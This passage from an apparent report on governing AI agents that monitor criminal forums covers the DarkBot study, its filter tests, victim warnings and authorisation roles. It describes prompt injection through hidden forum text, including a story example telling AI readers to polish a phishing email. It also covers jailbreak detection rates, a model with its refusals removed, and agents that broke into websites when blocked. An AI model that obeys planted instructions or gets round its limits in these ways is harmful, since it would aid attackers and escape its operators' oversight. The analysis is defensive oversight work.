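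A security company has less excuse for tempting people than Terre des Hommes had, because the company's purpose is to protect a client, not to catch offenders. The company should hold its agent to the European standard for police even where the law does not require this. Under that standard, the agent could ask about an existing offer, but could not suggest a crime, raise the reward for one or show interest in a future theft.

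### Whom to warn

An operator whose agent only reads criminal sources may still learn of a crime in time to stop it. The US Department of Justice advises promptly reporting ongoing or impending computer crimes to the FBI or the Secret Service, ideally through a contact the company already has. This is advice, so the operator's lawyers should also check whether any law requires a report.

Telling the police may not be enough. Moore and Clayton found that fake bank websites disappeared within about four hours when the bank knew about them, but took four days when it did not. Websites showing child abuse stayed up for about four weeks. They believe these sites lasted longer because the hotlines that received complaints told the police but not the companies hosting the sites, and police have more incentive to catch criminals than to get a website removed. An operator should therefore also tell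 whoever can stop the harm directly, such as the intended victim or the platform the criminals are misusing.

DarkBot's researchers did this with the CAPTCHA method, since Google could look for misuse of its model and GitHub for the fake accounts. Their rules apply equally to active data breaches, but they mention no report about the credit-repair company whose database was still open to a thief. The seller does not name the company in the published exchange, so the researchers may have been unable to identify it, though the police might have been able to.

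Moore and Clayton mostly did not warn banks during their first phishing study, even though some of the fake sites stayed online for weeks. Warnings would have changed how long the sites stayed online, which they were trying to measure. They would also have had to find the right contact at several hundred banks, and they had signed confidentiality agreements with the companies that supplied their data. They recommend that researchers avoid interfering while collecting data and help those affected after reaching their conclusions.

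A security company looking for threats to a client has no experiment to protect, so it can't justify silence in this way. It should also refuse any contract that would prevent it from warning a victim. Finding the right contact is still difficult, however, and automation makes the problem worse. If an agent finds 40 credible threats a day and each takes half an hour to check and pass on, the warnings will take 20 hours of staff time a day.

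An operator could reduce that burden by collecting less. Researchers who studied Torpig, a network of 180,000 infected computers, ended up with more than a million stolen passwords. One of them concluded that researchers should go out of their way to avoid collecting such data, because collecting it would oblige them to notify the victims. This is sensible advice about files that an agent doesn't need, but a poor reason to ignore posts about planned attacks, because the operator's ignorance of an attack doesn't make the intended victims any safer.

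### What a warning can cost

Warning a victim can expose the source of the information. If only a few members of a criminal group have seen a plan and the target suddenly changes its defences, they will wonder who talked. Moore and Clayton describe phishing kits that secretly sent copies of stolen details to a gang called Mr Brain. Many people in the field knew about this before the security company Netcraft published it in 2008. Moore and Clayton suspect that the publicity hampered the police, who lost a central store of victims' details when criminals stopped using the kits as supplied. An operator can reduce such risks by telling a victim what to look for without saying where the information came from.

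A warning can also disrupt an investigation. The Independent reported this concern about stings such as Sweetie. When there is time, the operator should ask the police before telling anyone else. If the attack is only hours away, the operator should tell the police and the victim at the same time.

The harm from false alarms is the hardest to judge. Forum members boast, and some may invent a threat to see who reacts. A hospital that shut down its email because of a hoax could harm patients, so the operator should say how sure it is and let the hospital decide how to respond. Sunde and Sunde propose a bot that would send warnings to suspected offenders, and they suggest including a link that anyone wrongly targeted could use to complain. People who receive a mistaken warning from a security company need a similar way to correct it.

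Warning a victim does not give an operator permission to intervene in the victim's systems. Rod Rasmussen, whose company removes phishing sites, found one on a machine that ran the emergency call system for a county in West Virginia. Nobody there had the passwords or expertise to fix it, and a careless change from outside could have led to deaths. His company forbids staff to alter anything on a compromised computer.

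The BBC was less careful in 2009, when it bought access to a network of hijacked computers and changed their wallpaper to warn the owners. Critics objected that it had paid criminals and had probably broken British law on computer misuse. An agent that finds a working password should not log in to leave the owner a warning.

### What DarkBot's filters caught

An instruction not to assist crime is useful only if the agent follows it. Bossi and colleagues tested two DarkBot agents separately, the one that checks replies for manipulation and the one that screens outgoing messages for forbidden subjects.

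The researchers tested the manipulation detector on 845 jailbreaks, which are prompts that people have written to make a language model ignore its rules. It detected 92.8% of them and missed about 61. They tested the outgoing filter on 347 harmful questions, and it blocked 311, or 89.6%. When they repeated the test with the questions rewritten in the forum slang that DarkBot uses, the filter blocked 85.6%, so about 50 questions got through instead of 36. Most of these were borderline, such as how to tattoo oneself.

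The complete system did better. When the researchers put the jailbreaks into three conversations about computer crime, DarkBot replied to none of the jailbreaks. But these were general-purpose jailbreaks, and another of DarkBot's agents discards replies unrelated to its question. A manipulation hidden in a relevant answer might work better, and Bossi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the design could be more effective.

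A bigger weakness is that the harmful questions covered subjects such as drugs, weapons, self-harm and terrorism but included no requests for help with hacking. DarkBot has to discuss hacking, so its filter allows the subject. The results therefore give little evidence of how well DarkBot avoids assisting the crimes it discusses most. Switching to a ready-made safety filter would not help. The researchers tried one, Llama Guard, and with its default settings it blocked most of the hacking discussions that DarkBot is meant to join.

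An operator would need a test made for this purpose. The operator could collect forum posts to which a correct and helpful reply would advance an attack, and have people check how often the agent gives such a reply.

### Two filters that may fail together

Bossi and colleagues estimate that a manipulation would get past both filters 1.04% of the time. They multiply the detector's failure rate of 7.2% by the outgoing filter's failure rate of 14.4%. They acknowledge that this assumes the two failures are independent and that both rates would hold for the same messages.

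The failures are probably not independent, because both filters run on the same language model, Qwen3-32B, and wording that confuses one may well confuse the other. The important measure is how often the outgoing filter fails in cases the detector has already missed.

| Outgoing filter's failure rate after the detector has failed | Attempts that pass both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 14.4%, if the failures are independent | 10 |
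| 50% | 36 |
| 100%, if the failures always coincide | 72 |

The number of harmful messages could exceed 72, because a skilled attacker might get past the detector more than 7.2% of the time. It could also be lower, because an undetected manipulation does not always work. The researchers could narrow the range by running both filters on the same successful manipulations and counting how many pass both. Operators should run this test before relying on such an estimate, preferably with a different model for each filter.

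### Instructions hidden in forum posts

A hostile post can influence even an agent that never talks to anyone. A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the text it is reading as words, and it can treat the text as instructions. Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this. A forum member who suspects that companies use AI to read the site could add a line telling any AI system to reveal its client's name or open a certain link. If the line is in white text on a white background, human readers will not see it.

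Such a line could lead to any of the wrongs in this section. It might tell the agent to correct the malware in the next post, or to offer money for stolen data. It might also say that the thread is a training exercise that nobody needs to report. This last case would be particularly hard for the operator to notice, because the only sign would be the absence of an alert.

DarkBot's detector checks replies to the bot but not the opening post of a thread, which other agents check only for relevance and forbidden subjects. The agent that judges a thread's tone can't pass on a planted instruction, because it outputs only fixed labels such as "informal" or "paranoid". But the agent that writes the questions also reads the thread, so a planted instruction could still reach it.

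The damage an attacker can cause depends on what the agent can do. DarkBot can post messages but never downloads files, so an attacker might get it to write something harmful but could not make it fetch malware. A collection agent with a browser and an archive of stolen data could cause much more damage.

The operator should assume that some instructions planted in posts will work. It can have a model without tools read the posts, and have an ordinary program accept only certain facts from that model, such as a price or a date. It can also send an alert whenever a post names a client, even if the model classifies the post as harmless. This will produce more false alarms, but planted instructions will be less likely to keep the operator from noticing a threat.

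### A prize for the best email

The hospital's director suggests entering the seller's competition with a marked email, which the hospital's systems would recognise and block. If the email won, the hospital would get its records back without paying. The company should refuse. A convincing email is the kind of useful information that the Department warns against giving, and the seller could remove the mark and send it. A strong entry would also encourage the other contestants to improve theirs. The police can decide under their own rules whether to try something similar.

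The agent keeps reading the thread, which any registered member can see. Six people submit entries. The best is an email that claims to come from the hospital's payroll department and asks staff to confirm their bank details before a deadline. Its author plans to send it at seven on Monday morning and asks whether anyone can make it sound more American. Below it, another member writes that any AI assistant reading the thread should post a corrected version.

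The agent can't post, so the instruction has no effect. Even asking "Which staff will you send it to?" would be a mistake, because the answer could help the other five contestants. The company already knows enough to warn the hospital and the FBI.

The warning can be short and doesn't need to mention the forum. The hospital can tell its staff that payroll never asks for bank details by email, and it can block messages that use the draft's wording. If the author was only boasting, the hospital will have lost very little.

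The agent finds the email at ten past two on Saturday morning and sends the analyst an alert. The analyst is away for the weekend and reads it at nine on Sunday evening, ten hours before the attack.

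## Who authorises, supervises and answers for the agent

The analyst phones the hospital at five past nine on Sunday evening, and its IT staff block any message that uses the draft's wording. By then, the agent's alert has been waiting for almost 43 hours. The agent had done its job and the analyst was off duty, but the company had asked nobody else to read alerts over the weekend.

If the email had gone out on Saturday, the hospital would have wanted to know who was at fault. Before anything goes wrong, an operator needs to establish who authorises the work before it begins, who supervises the agent and can see what it is doing and stop it, and who is responsible for explaining any harm afterwards and putting it right. An organisation can handle one of these well and neglect the others, as the security company did when it had lawyers to approve the check on the stolen sample but nobody to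 read a warning at two in the morning.

Universities, companies and police forces all have arrangements for people who investigate criminals. Some parts of these arrangements work better than others when the investigator is software.

### How a university approved DarkBot

Bossi and colleagues give more detail than most researchers about the approval of DarkBot, their forum chatbot. Before starting, they prepared four documents. The first described what data they would collect, their legal basis for collecting it and how they would protect it. The second was a data protection impact assessment, which analyses the risks to the people in the data and the measures against those risks. The third was a formal request for ethical review. In the fourth, the lead researcher promised to have everyone on the project sign a non-disclosure agreement.

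The department's privacy officer and the university's data protection officer first reviewed the documents, and both concluded that the work would be lawful, proportionate and compliant with the GDPR. The team then sent everything to the university's research ethics committee, which approved the study after discussing its methods and safeguards in detail with the team at a hearing.

This was a serious review, because a committee that meets the researchers can ask about things a form may not cover, such as what the bot will do if somebody confesses to a crime. But DarkBot writes its own messages, so the committee could only approve a plan, such as asking "clarifying or exploratory questions". It could not review the messages themselves in advance, including the bot's claim to be "always looking for good fullz".

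Bossi and colleagues mention no further check by the committee once the bot was running. After the trial, they read private messages that members had sent to the bot's accounts, but they do not say whether the committee had agreed to this. A committee could reduce this problem with little extra work by approving a short first stage and reading the agent's messages before deciding on the rest.

### What ethics boards tend to miss

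Researchers who deal with ethics boards often doubt that the boards understand their work. Amin, Athar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement*, interviewed 16 members of a European research group that studies how the internet works, partly through large-scale scans. Many felt that boards lacked the technical knowledge to spot hidden risks and approved projects without fully understanding them. They also complained of delays and of requirements that differed between institutions. They relied more on supervisors and colleagues than on the boards.

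The interviewees all came from one group, and researchers have an interest in criticising the people who can delay them. But their main complaint matches a well-known failure. A team tested whether it could slip security flaws into the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, by experimenting on the live project without its developers' consent. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, recount that the team had not realised it was experimenting on people. Conference reviewers told the team to consult its ethics board, which decided that the study did not involve human subjects. The team eventually withdrew its paper.

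A board that applied the same test to a collection agent could make the same mistake, particularly if the application described the agent as software that processes text. The application should therefore include examples of what the agent might say and to whom.

Many projects never reach an ethics board. In the 2017 Cambridge study of research on stolen data, only two of the 28 papers examined reported a board's approval. American institutions must review government-funded research on human subjects, but Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that in other countries review may be left to the researchers or depend on who funds the work.

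Security researchers still treat the Menlo Report as their main reference, but the US Department of Homeland Security has archived it without replacing it. Its principles remain useful, although no official body is now updating them for AI agents.

Amin and colleagues cite a proposal for "federated ethics boards", which would spread responsibility for review across several institutions. This seems well suited to collection agents, because few universities will see enough such projects to develop expertise. A shared board could also include somebody who has worked on criminal forums and somebody who speaks for victims.

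### What a leading conference required in 2026

Conferences can demand ethical reasoning even from researchers who have no ethics board. USENIX, which runs one of the four leading security conferences, required every paper submitted for its August 2026 meeting to include an ethics appendix of up to one page. Authors had to identify everyone the research or its publication might affect, describe the harms and what they had done to reduce them, and explain why they decided to go ahead. They also had to attest that they believed the research was ethical. The organisers could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate.

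USENIX did not accept a board's approval as a substitute, because it does not expect boards to understand security research well or to know the field's norms. Authors also could not simply point to earlier work that had used the same procedure. USENIX advised researchers to consider carefully whether they needed to deceive participants, and generally to explain even mild deception to them afterwards. Bossi and colleagues report no such explanation to the forum members who talked to DarkBot.

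USENIX dropped the requirement for an appendix at the next edition, and for 2027 it only "strongly encourages" one. Its reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper and may reject a paper on those grounds. The organisers expect established methods to need little discussion, so that everyone can concentrate on research with new or substantial risks. That is a reasonable aim, since a compulsory page encourages routine answers. Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers from the four leading conferences in 2024 and found that authors often reported a board's approval but seldom weighed harms against benefits. An agent that talks to criminals should still count as a new risk, so its developers would be unwise to omit the appendix.

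Conference review is more fundamentally limited because it happens after the experiment. Reviewers can refuse to publish a study, but they cannot withdraw messages the agent has already sent. The threat of rejection also has no effect on a security company that does not want to publish.

### Rules of engagement in companies

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on a university or a publisher. A security company may have neither an ethics board nor any legal duty to create one. The Department of Justice advises such companies to write rules of engagement, which limit what staff and contractors may do when they deal with criminals. The rules should cover, for example, how to gain access to a forum, create a false identity and handle conduct that might be criminal. The company's lawyers should check them before anyone starts work.

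The Department's reasons for this are that people who have thought about a situation beforehand are less likely to do something rash, and that written rules may help the company if it later faces a prosecution, a lawsuit or a regulator. The Department also recommends documenting each operation's plan and keeping records of what staff did online and how they used the information. These records can help investigators distinguish authorised work from that of a rogue employee.

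Rules written for employees need some adapting before an agent can follow them. An employee who reads "consult the legal department before contacting a seller" knows whom to phone. For an agent, the operator should build the rule into the software, so that it holds each message to a seller until a lawyer approves it.

The company should also keep a separate note of who set the task, for what purpose, with which tools and until what date, because an agent's log can list every page it opened without showing that anybody gave permission. Without an end date, an agent started for one client in March could still be following the same seller in December.

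The Department's advice to contact the FBI or the Secret Service early applies here too, but describing a project to either agency in general terms does not count as getting permission for what the software does later.

The weakness of this arrangement is that everyone involved works for the company or is paid by it. Its lawyers' job is to protect it from legal risk, and a plan that is legally safe for the company can still harm the people whose records the company handles. A small company can't easily set up a full ethics board, but it can ask one outsider with no stake in the contract to review any plan that involves deception or victims' data.

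### How British police authorise undercover sources

British police have a more elaborate system for sources, meaning informers and undercover officers. Under the Home Office code of practice, a senior authorising officer personally decides whether to permit the use of a source. A handler directs the source from day to day, records what they report and looks after their safety. A controller supervises the handler. The authorising officer must not be the source, the handler or the controller, and should if possible be independent of the investigation.

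The application must explain why the operation is necessary, what the source will do and how it might intrude on people who are not its targets. It must also include information that weakens the case for going ahead. The authorising officer should refuse if the police could reasonably get the same information by less intrusive means.

A written authorisation normally lasts for 12 months, with regular reviews, and the authorising officer must cancel it sooner if the reasons for it no longer hold. In an emergency the officer can give permission orally, but it lapses after 72 hours. The Home Office does not accept that a case is urgent merely because somebody forgot to apply in time. The same rule would be useful for companies, because many decisions will become urgent at the weekend if the operator has not planned for it.

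The code also requires that, if a source does something unforeseen, the handler record it as soon as practicable and assess whether the existing authorisation covers it. If that is doubtful, the authorising officer decides. This procedure suits an agent better than a single approval at the start, because an agent that chooses its own steps will regularly do things nobody listed.

Police must keep the main records for at least five years and report serious errors, such as using a source without lawful authorisation, to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner within ten working days of establishing them. According to *Covert human intelligence sources*, published by the Commissioner's office (IPCO), its inspectors check whether the police have documented every contact with a source, whether the authorising officer properly considered and explained the decision, and whether the risk assessments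 are up to date. University committees and company lawyers do not normally face outside checks of this kind.

### Whether software can be a source

The British definition of a covert source covers only "a person". If the police concluded that a chatbot's conversations therefore needed no authorisation, they could avoid the authorisation rules by replacing an undercover officer with software, and the person being deceived would lose all the protection those rules provide.

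The better reading is that the officer who deploys the chatbot is the source and the chatbot is equipment. Under the code, a source who wears a recording device needs no separate authorisation for it, provided the device is used only in the source's presence. By analogy, an officer who reads the replies and approves each message is present in the conversation. If the officer starts 50 conversations and goes home, they are no longer present, and it is less clear that their authorisation would cover the messages the chatbot sends overnight.

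Some of the code's other rules would be awkward for an agent that holds many conversations. One authorisation can cover several sources, but usually only if their activities, their targets and the risks are the same. When several officers share one false identity online, the authorisation must identify each officer and what each may do. A force that used an agent would at least need to record which messages the software wrote and which officer was in charge at the time.

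The Home Office also tells police to consider whether a source is much more technically skilled than the people supervising that source, because that can make oversight less effective. An agent that can write fluent Russian slang, supervised by an officer who reads only English, is a clear example.

The British code separates the source's managers from the investigators partly to protect the source, who could be killed if exposed. Software doesn't need that protection. But the separation also ensures that the person who judges whether an intrusion is justified is not the person who most wants the information. That matters just as much when the source is a machine, so it would be a mistake to drop the authorising officer along with the welfare checks. Parliament could remove the doubt by stating that a public authority needs the same authorisation for a covert relationship whether a person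 or a program conducts it.

| | University | Security company | British police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who permits the work | Ethics board, after a privacy review | Managers and lawyers | Authorising officer outside the source's chain of command |
| Who supervises it | The researchers themselves | Whoever the company appoints | Handler and controller |
| Who checks from outside | Reviewers, if the work is published | Usually nobody | IPCO's inspectors |
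| Main weakness with an agent | Approval comes before the agent has written anything | The company judges its own work | The law assumes that a source is a person |

### A thousand decisions a day

An operator can estimate in advance how much time supervision will take. Google's service, for example, handles up to 10 million events a day. If we assume that one in 10,000 needs a person's decision, such as whether to open a file or warn a company, that makes up to 1,000 decisions a day. At two minutes each, they would take about 33 hours, which is more than four people could cover in eight-hour shifts without a break.

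The result depends heavily on what counts as a decision. If one event in 100,000 needs a decision, one person could finish in under three and a half hours. If one in 1,000 does, the work would occupy more than 40 people. An operator therefore has more to gain from limiting what the agent can do than from hiring reviewers. For example, if the agent cannot download files, nobody has to decide whether it should download one.

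Conversation produces far fewer decisions than reading does. DarkBot posted 213 messages during its live trial, which lasted about three weeks on one of the two main forums and a month on the other. Approving every message would have taken roughly seven hours in total at two minutes each, or about 36 hours at ten minutes each, spread over a month. Taking an hour to answer would not have exposed the bot, because the typical wait for a first reply was nearly three hours on BlackHatWorld and more than seven on Dread.

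### Approving, watching and auditing

LURE's researchers approved every message before it was sent, while DarkBot's only watched the live conversations, so they may not have seen a message before the forum's members did. DarkBot's supervisors may have considered its untrue statements acceptable, but approving each message would have required them to make that decision every time.

One weakness of approval is that people stop reading carefully. An analyst who has approved 300 harmless messages will probably spend only a few seconds on the next one. The operator can test for this by occasionally adding a message that breaks the rules and checking whether the analyst rejects it.

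Auditing the logs takes the least work of any method, but it finds problems only after they have happened. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, one of which is seriously wrong, and an auditor checks a random 100. The auditor has a 10% chance of finding the mistake on a given day and about a 96% chance of finding at least one within 30 days. On average, the auditor first finds one on the tenth day, after the agent has made about ten. That delay is tolerable if the agent has been misjudging which posts are relevant, but not if it has been writing to sellers.

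The operator should therefore choose the method according to how easily a mistake can be undone. A person should approve any action that cannot be undone, including every message and every download of stolen data. Someone should watch when the agent first enters a forum, when it is most likely to meet something its operator did not expect. Audits are enough for reading and sorting, and they can also show whether the approvers are doing their job.

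The person on duty needs to be able to stop the agent without its cooperation, by cutting its connection and cancelling its passwords. An agent that tries to break into a website when its requests fail, as some did in the Transluce study, may not obey an instruction to stop.

Operators also need to decide what happens when nobody answers the agent. If it asks for permission and gets no reply, the request should lapse. If it warns of an attack and gets no reply, the warning should go to a second person after, say, 15 minutes, and then to a third. The alert about the payroll email went only to one analyst's inbox.

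### The argument that nobody is to blame

Supervision will sometimes fail, and an agent may then do serious harm that nobody intended. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that in such cases it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

His argument starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. The owner of a lathe can know how it will behave. But a machine that learns changes its behaviour through experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. If they could not have predicted or prevented a particular act, it seems unjust to blame them for it, and the machine itself cannot be blamed. Society would then have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

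Matthias wrote about machines that keep learning while in use, which most language models do not do by themselves. His argument still applies because it depends only on the machine being unpredictable, and an agent that reads strangers' posts and plans its own steps is unpredictable. For example, the analyst in Ohio did not foresee that the agent would draft a counter-offer of $12,000.

The usual reply is that the operator chose the task, the tools and the limits. Anyone could have predicted that an agent with a wallet might offer to pay for something, even though the analyst could not have predicted the figure of $12,000. People are often responsible for a kind of harm even if they didn't foresee the particular instance, as when someone lets a large dog loose in a playground and it bites a child.

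This reply succeeds in most of the relevant cases. An operator that gives an agent access to live criminal sites can now read about agents that attacked websites, spent money they should not have and invented false identities. An operator that took no precautions is to blame if its own agent does one of these things, even if the details are surprising.

The reply is less convincing when an operator took every reasonable precaution and the agent did something nobody had seen before. Blaming the operator may then be unfair, and Matthias has identified a real problem. But the victims still need an explanation, a remedy and some assurance that it will not happen again, and an operator can owe them all of that without being to blame. American sanctions law, for example, already imposes strict civil liability. The operator benefits from running the agent, so it is fairer for the operator than for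 a patient to bear the losses from an unforeseeable accident.

Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person inside an organisation. If a company gives one analyst 1,000 decisions a day, the analyst will miss something, and the log will show which button they pressed. A "human in the loop" who isn't given enough time mainly serves as someone to blame. The manager who set the workload is more responsible for the mistake than the analyst.

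### What falls to the model's maker

The company that trained the model has some responsibility too, because it controls things the operator cannot see. It should test how the model behaves when a task is blocked, publish the failures it finds and correct the serious ones. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can also watch for misuse. It usually doesn't know the client, the forum or the purpose of the search, so it can't judge whether a particular question to a seller is justified.

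If an agent breaks into a site after its operator told it only to read, the maker and the operator may both be at fault, the maker because its model ignored the instruction and the operator for relying on an instruction alone. The victim should not have to work out how much each is to blame. It is simpler for the operator to answer to the victim first and then claim against the maker if their contract allows it.

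The division changes when an operator removes the model's refusals. DarkBot's question-writing agent ran on a version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, that had been "abliterated", meaning that somebody had altered its internal values so that it no longer declined requests. Bossi and colleagues got this version from the model-sharing site Hugging Face rather than making it themselves. The agents that analysed threads, identified attack techniques and reviewed draft questions also used it. The final filter on outgoing messages ran on an ordinary model, Qwen3.

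The team needed a model that would discuss malware, and was sensible not to use the modified one for the final check. But refusals are a safety feature, and an operator who removes them becomes responsible for preventing the same harm. If the modified model had written instructions for an attack, Google could fairly have said that it trained its own version to decline. The operator would have had to show that another safeguard served the same purpose, but the tests of DarkBot's outgoing filter included no requests for help with hacking.

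Running the model on private hardware further increases the operator's share of responsibility. It protects the forum members' data, as the team intended, but no outside company is looking for signs of misuse, so the operator of a modified model is the only party able to notice that something has gone wrong.

Others share responsibility with the operator. A maker that publishes a model's weights can foresee that people will remove its refusals, and whoever publishes the altered version intends that removal. Both are partly responsible for making the tool available, although neither had a say in how a particular operator used it. DarkBot's developers release their code only for scientific use and require applicants to describe their plans and justify them ethically. They also accept some responsibility for the requests they choose to approve.

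### Named roles in the hospital case

The security company's procedures have been too informal. The analyst gave the agent its task, ran it, and approved the download of the stolen sample, work that the British system would divide between at least two people. The company also had nobody on duty at the weekend.

A better arrangement needs only a few people. The company's head of intelligence acts as the authorising officer and does not run searches. The analyst runs the agent. Staff take turns as duty officer, receiving alerts at all hours. A lawyer advises, and the hospital's director decides matters that belong to the hospital.

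| Decision | Who makes it | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Set the task, the tools and the end date | Head of intelligence, with the lawyer's advice | Nothing until this is done |
| Read the public listing | Analyst | Read it and save the text |
| Register under an invented name | Head of intelligence, after the lawyer checks the forum's rules | Use the account to read |
| Send the seller a question | Head of intelligence approves it and the analyst sends it | Suggest a draft and watch for a reply |
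| Check 20 records from the sample | Head of intelligence approves the download and the director supplies the hashes | Receive the number of matches |
| Pay the seller | Director, with legal advice, though the company may refuse to help | Report the price |
| Use a stolen password or enter the email competition | Nobody at the company or the hospital | Nothing |
| Warn the hospital and the FBI | Duty officer | Send the alert |
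| Stop the agent | Duty officer, analyst or head of intelligence, without asking anyone | Nothing |

The rule about stopping the agent is deliberately looser than the others. No one should need permission to stop it, because an unnecessary stop loses the company a few hours of intelligence, while a delay could do much more harm. Restarting the agent should require a new authorisation from the head of intelligence.

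The head of intelligence still has an interest in keeping the client happy. The company therefore asks a researcher from a nearby university to read a sample of the logs and approvals every three months and report to its board. This is much weaker than an inspection by IPCO because the company can end the arrangement at any time, but somebody outside the company will see the decisions.

The payroll email reaches the hospital at 7:02 on Monday morning, and the filter stops it. The company then has to account for the 43-hour delay. The analyst was entitled to a weekend off, and the agent had sent its alert within minutes. The head of intelligence phones the hospital's director to explain the delay, because they had let the agent run seven days a week with staff for only five.
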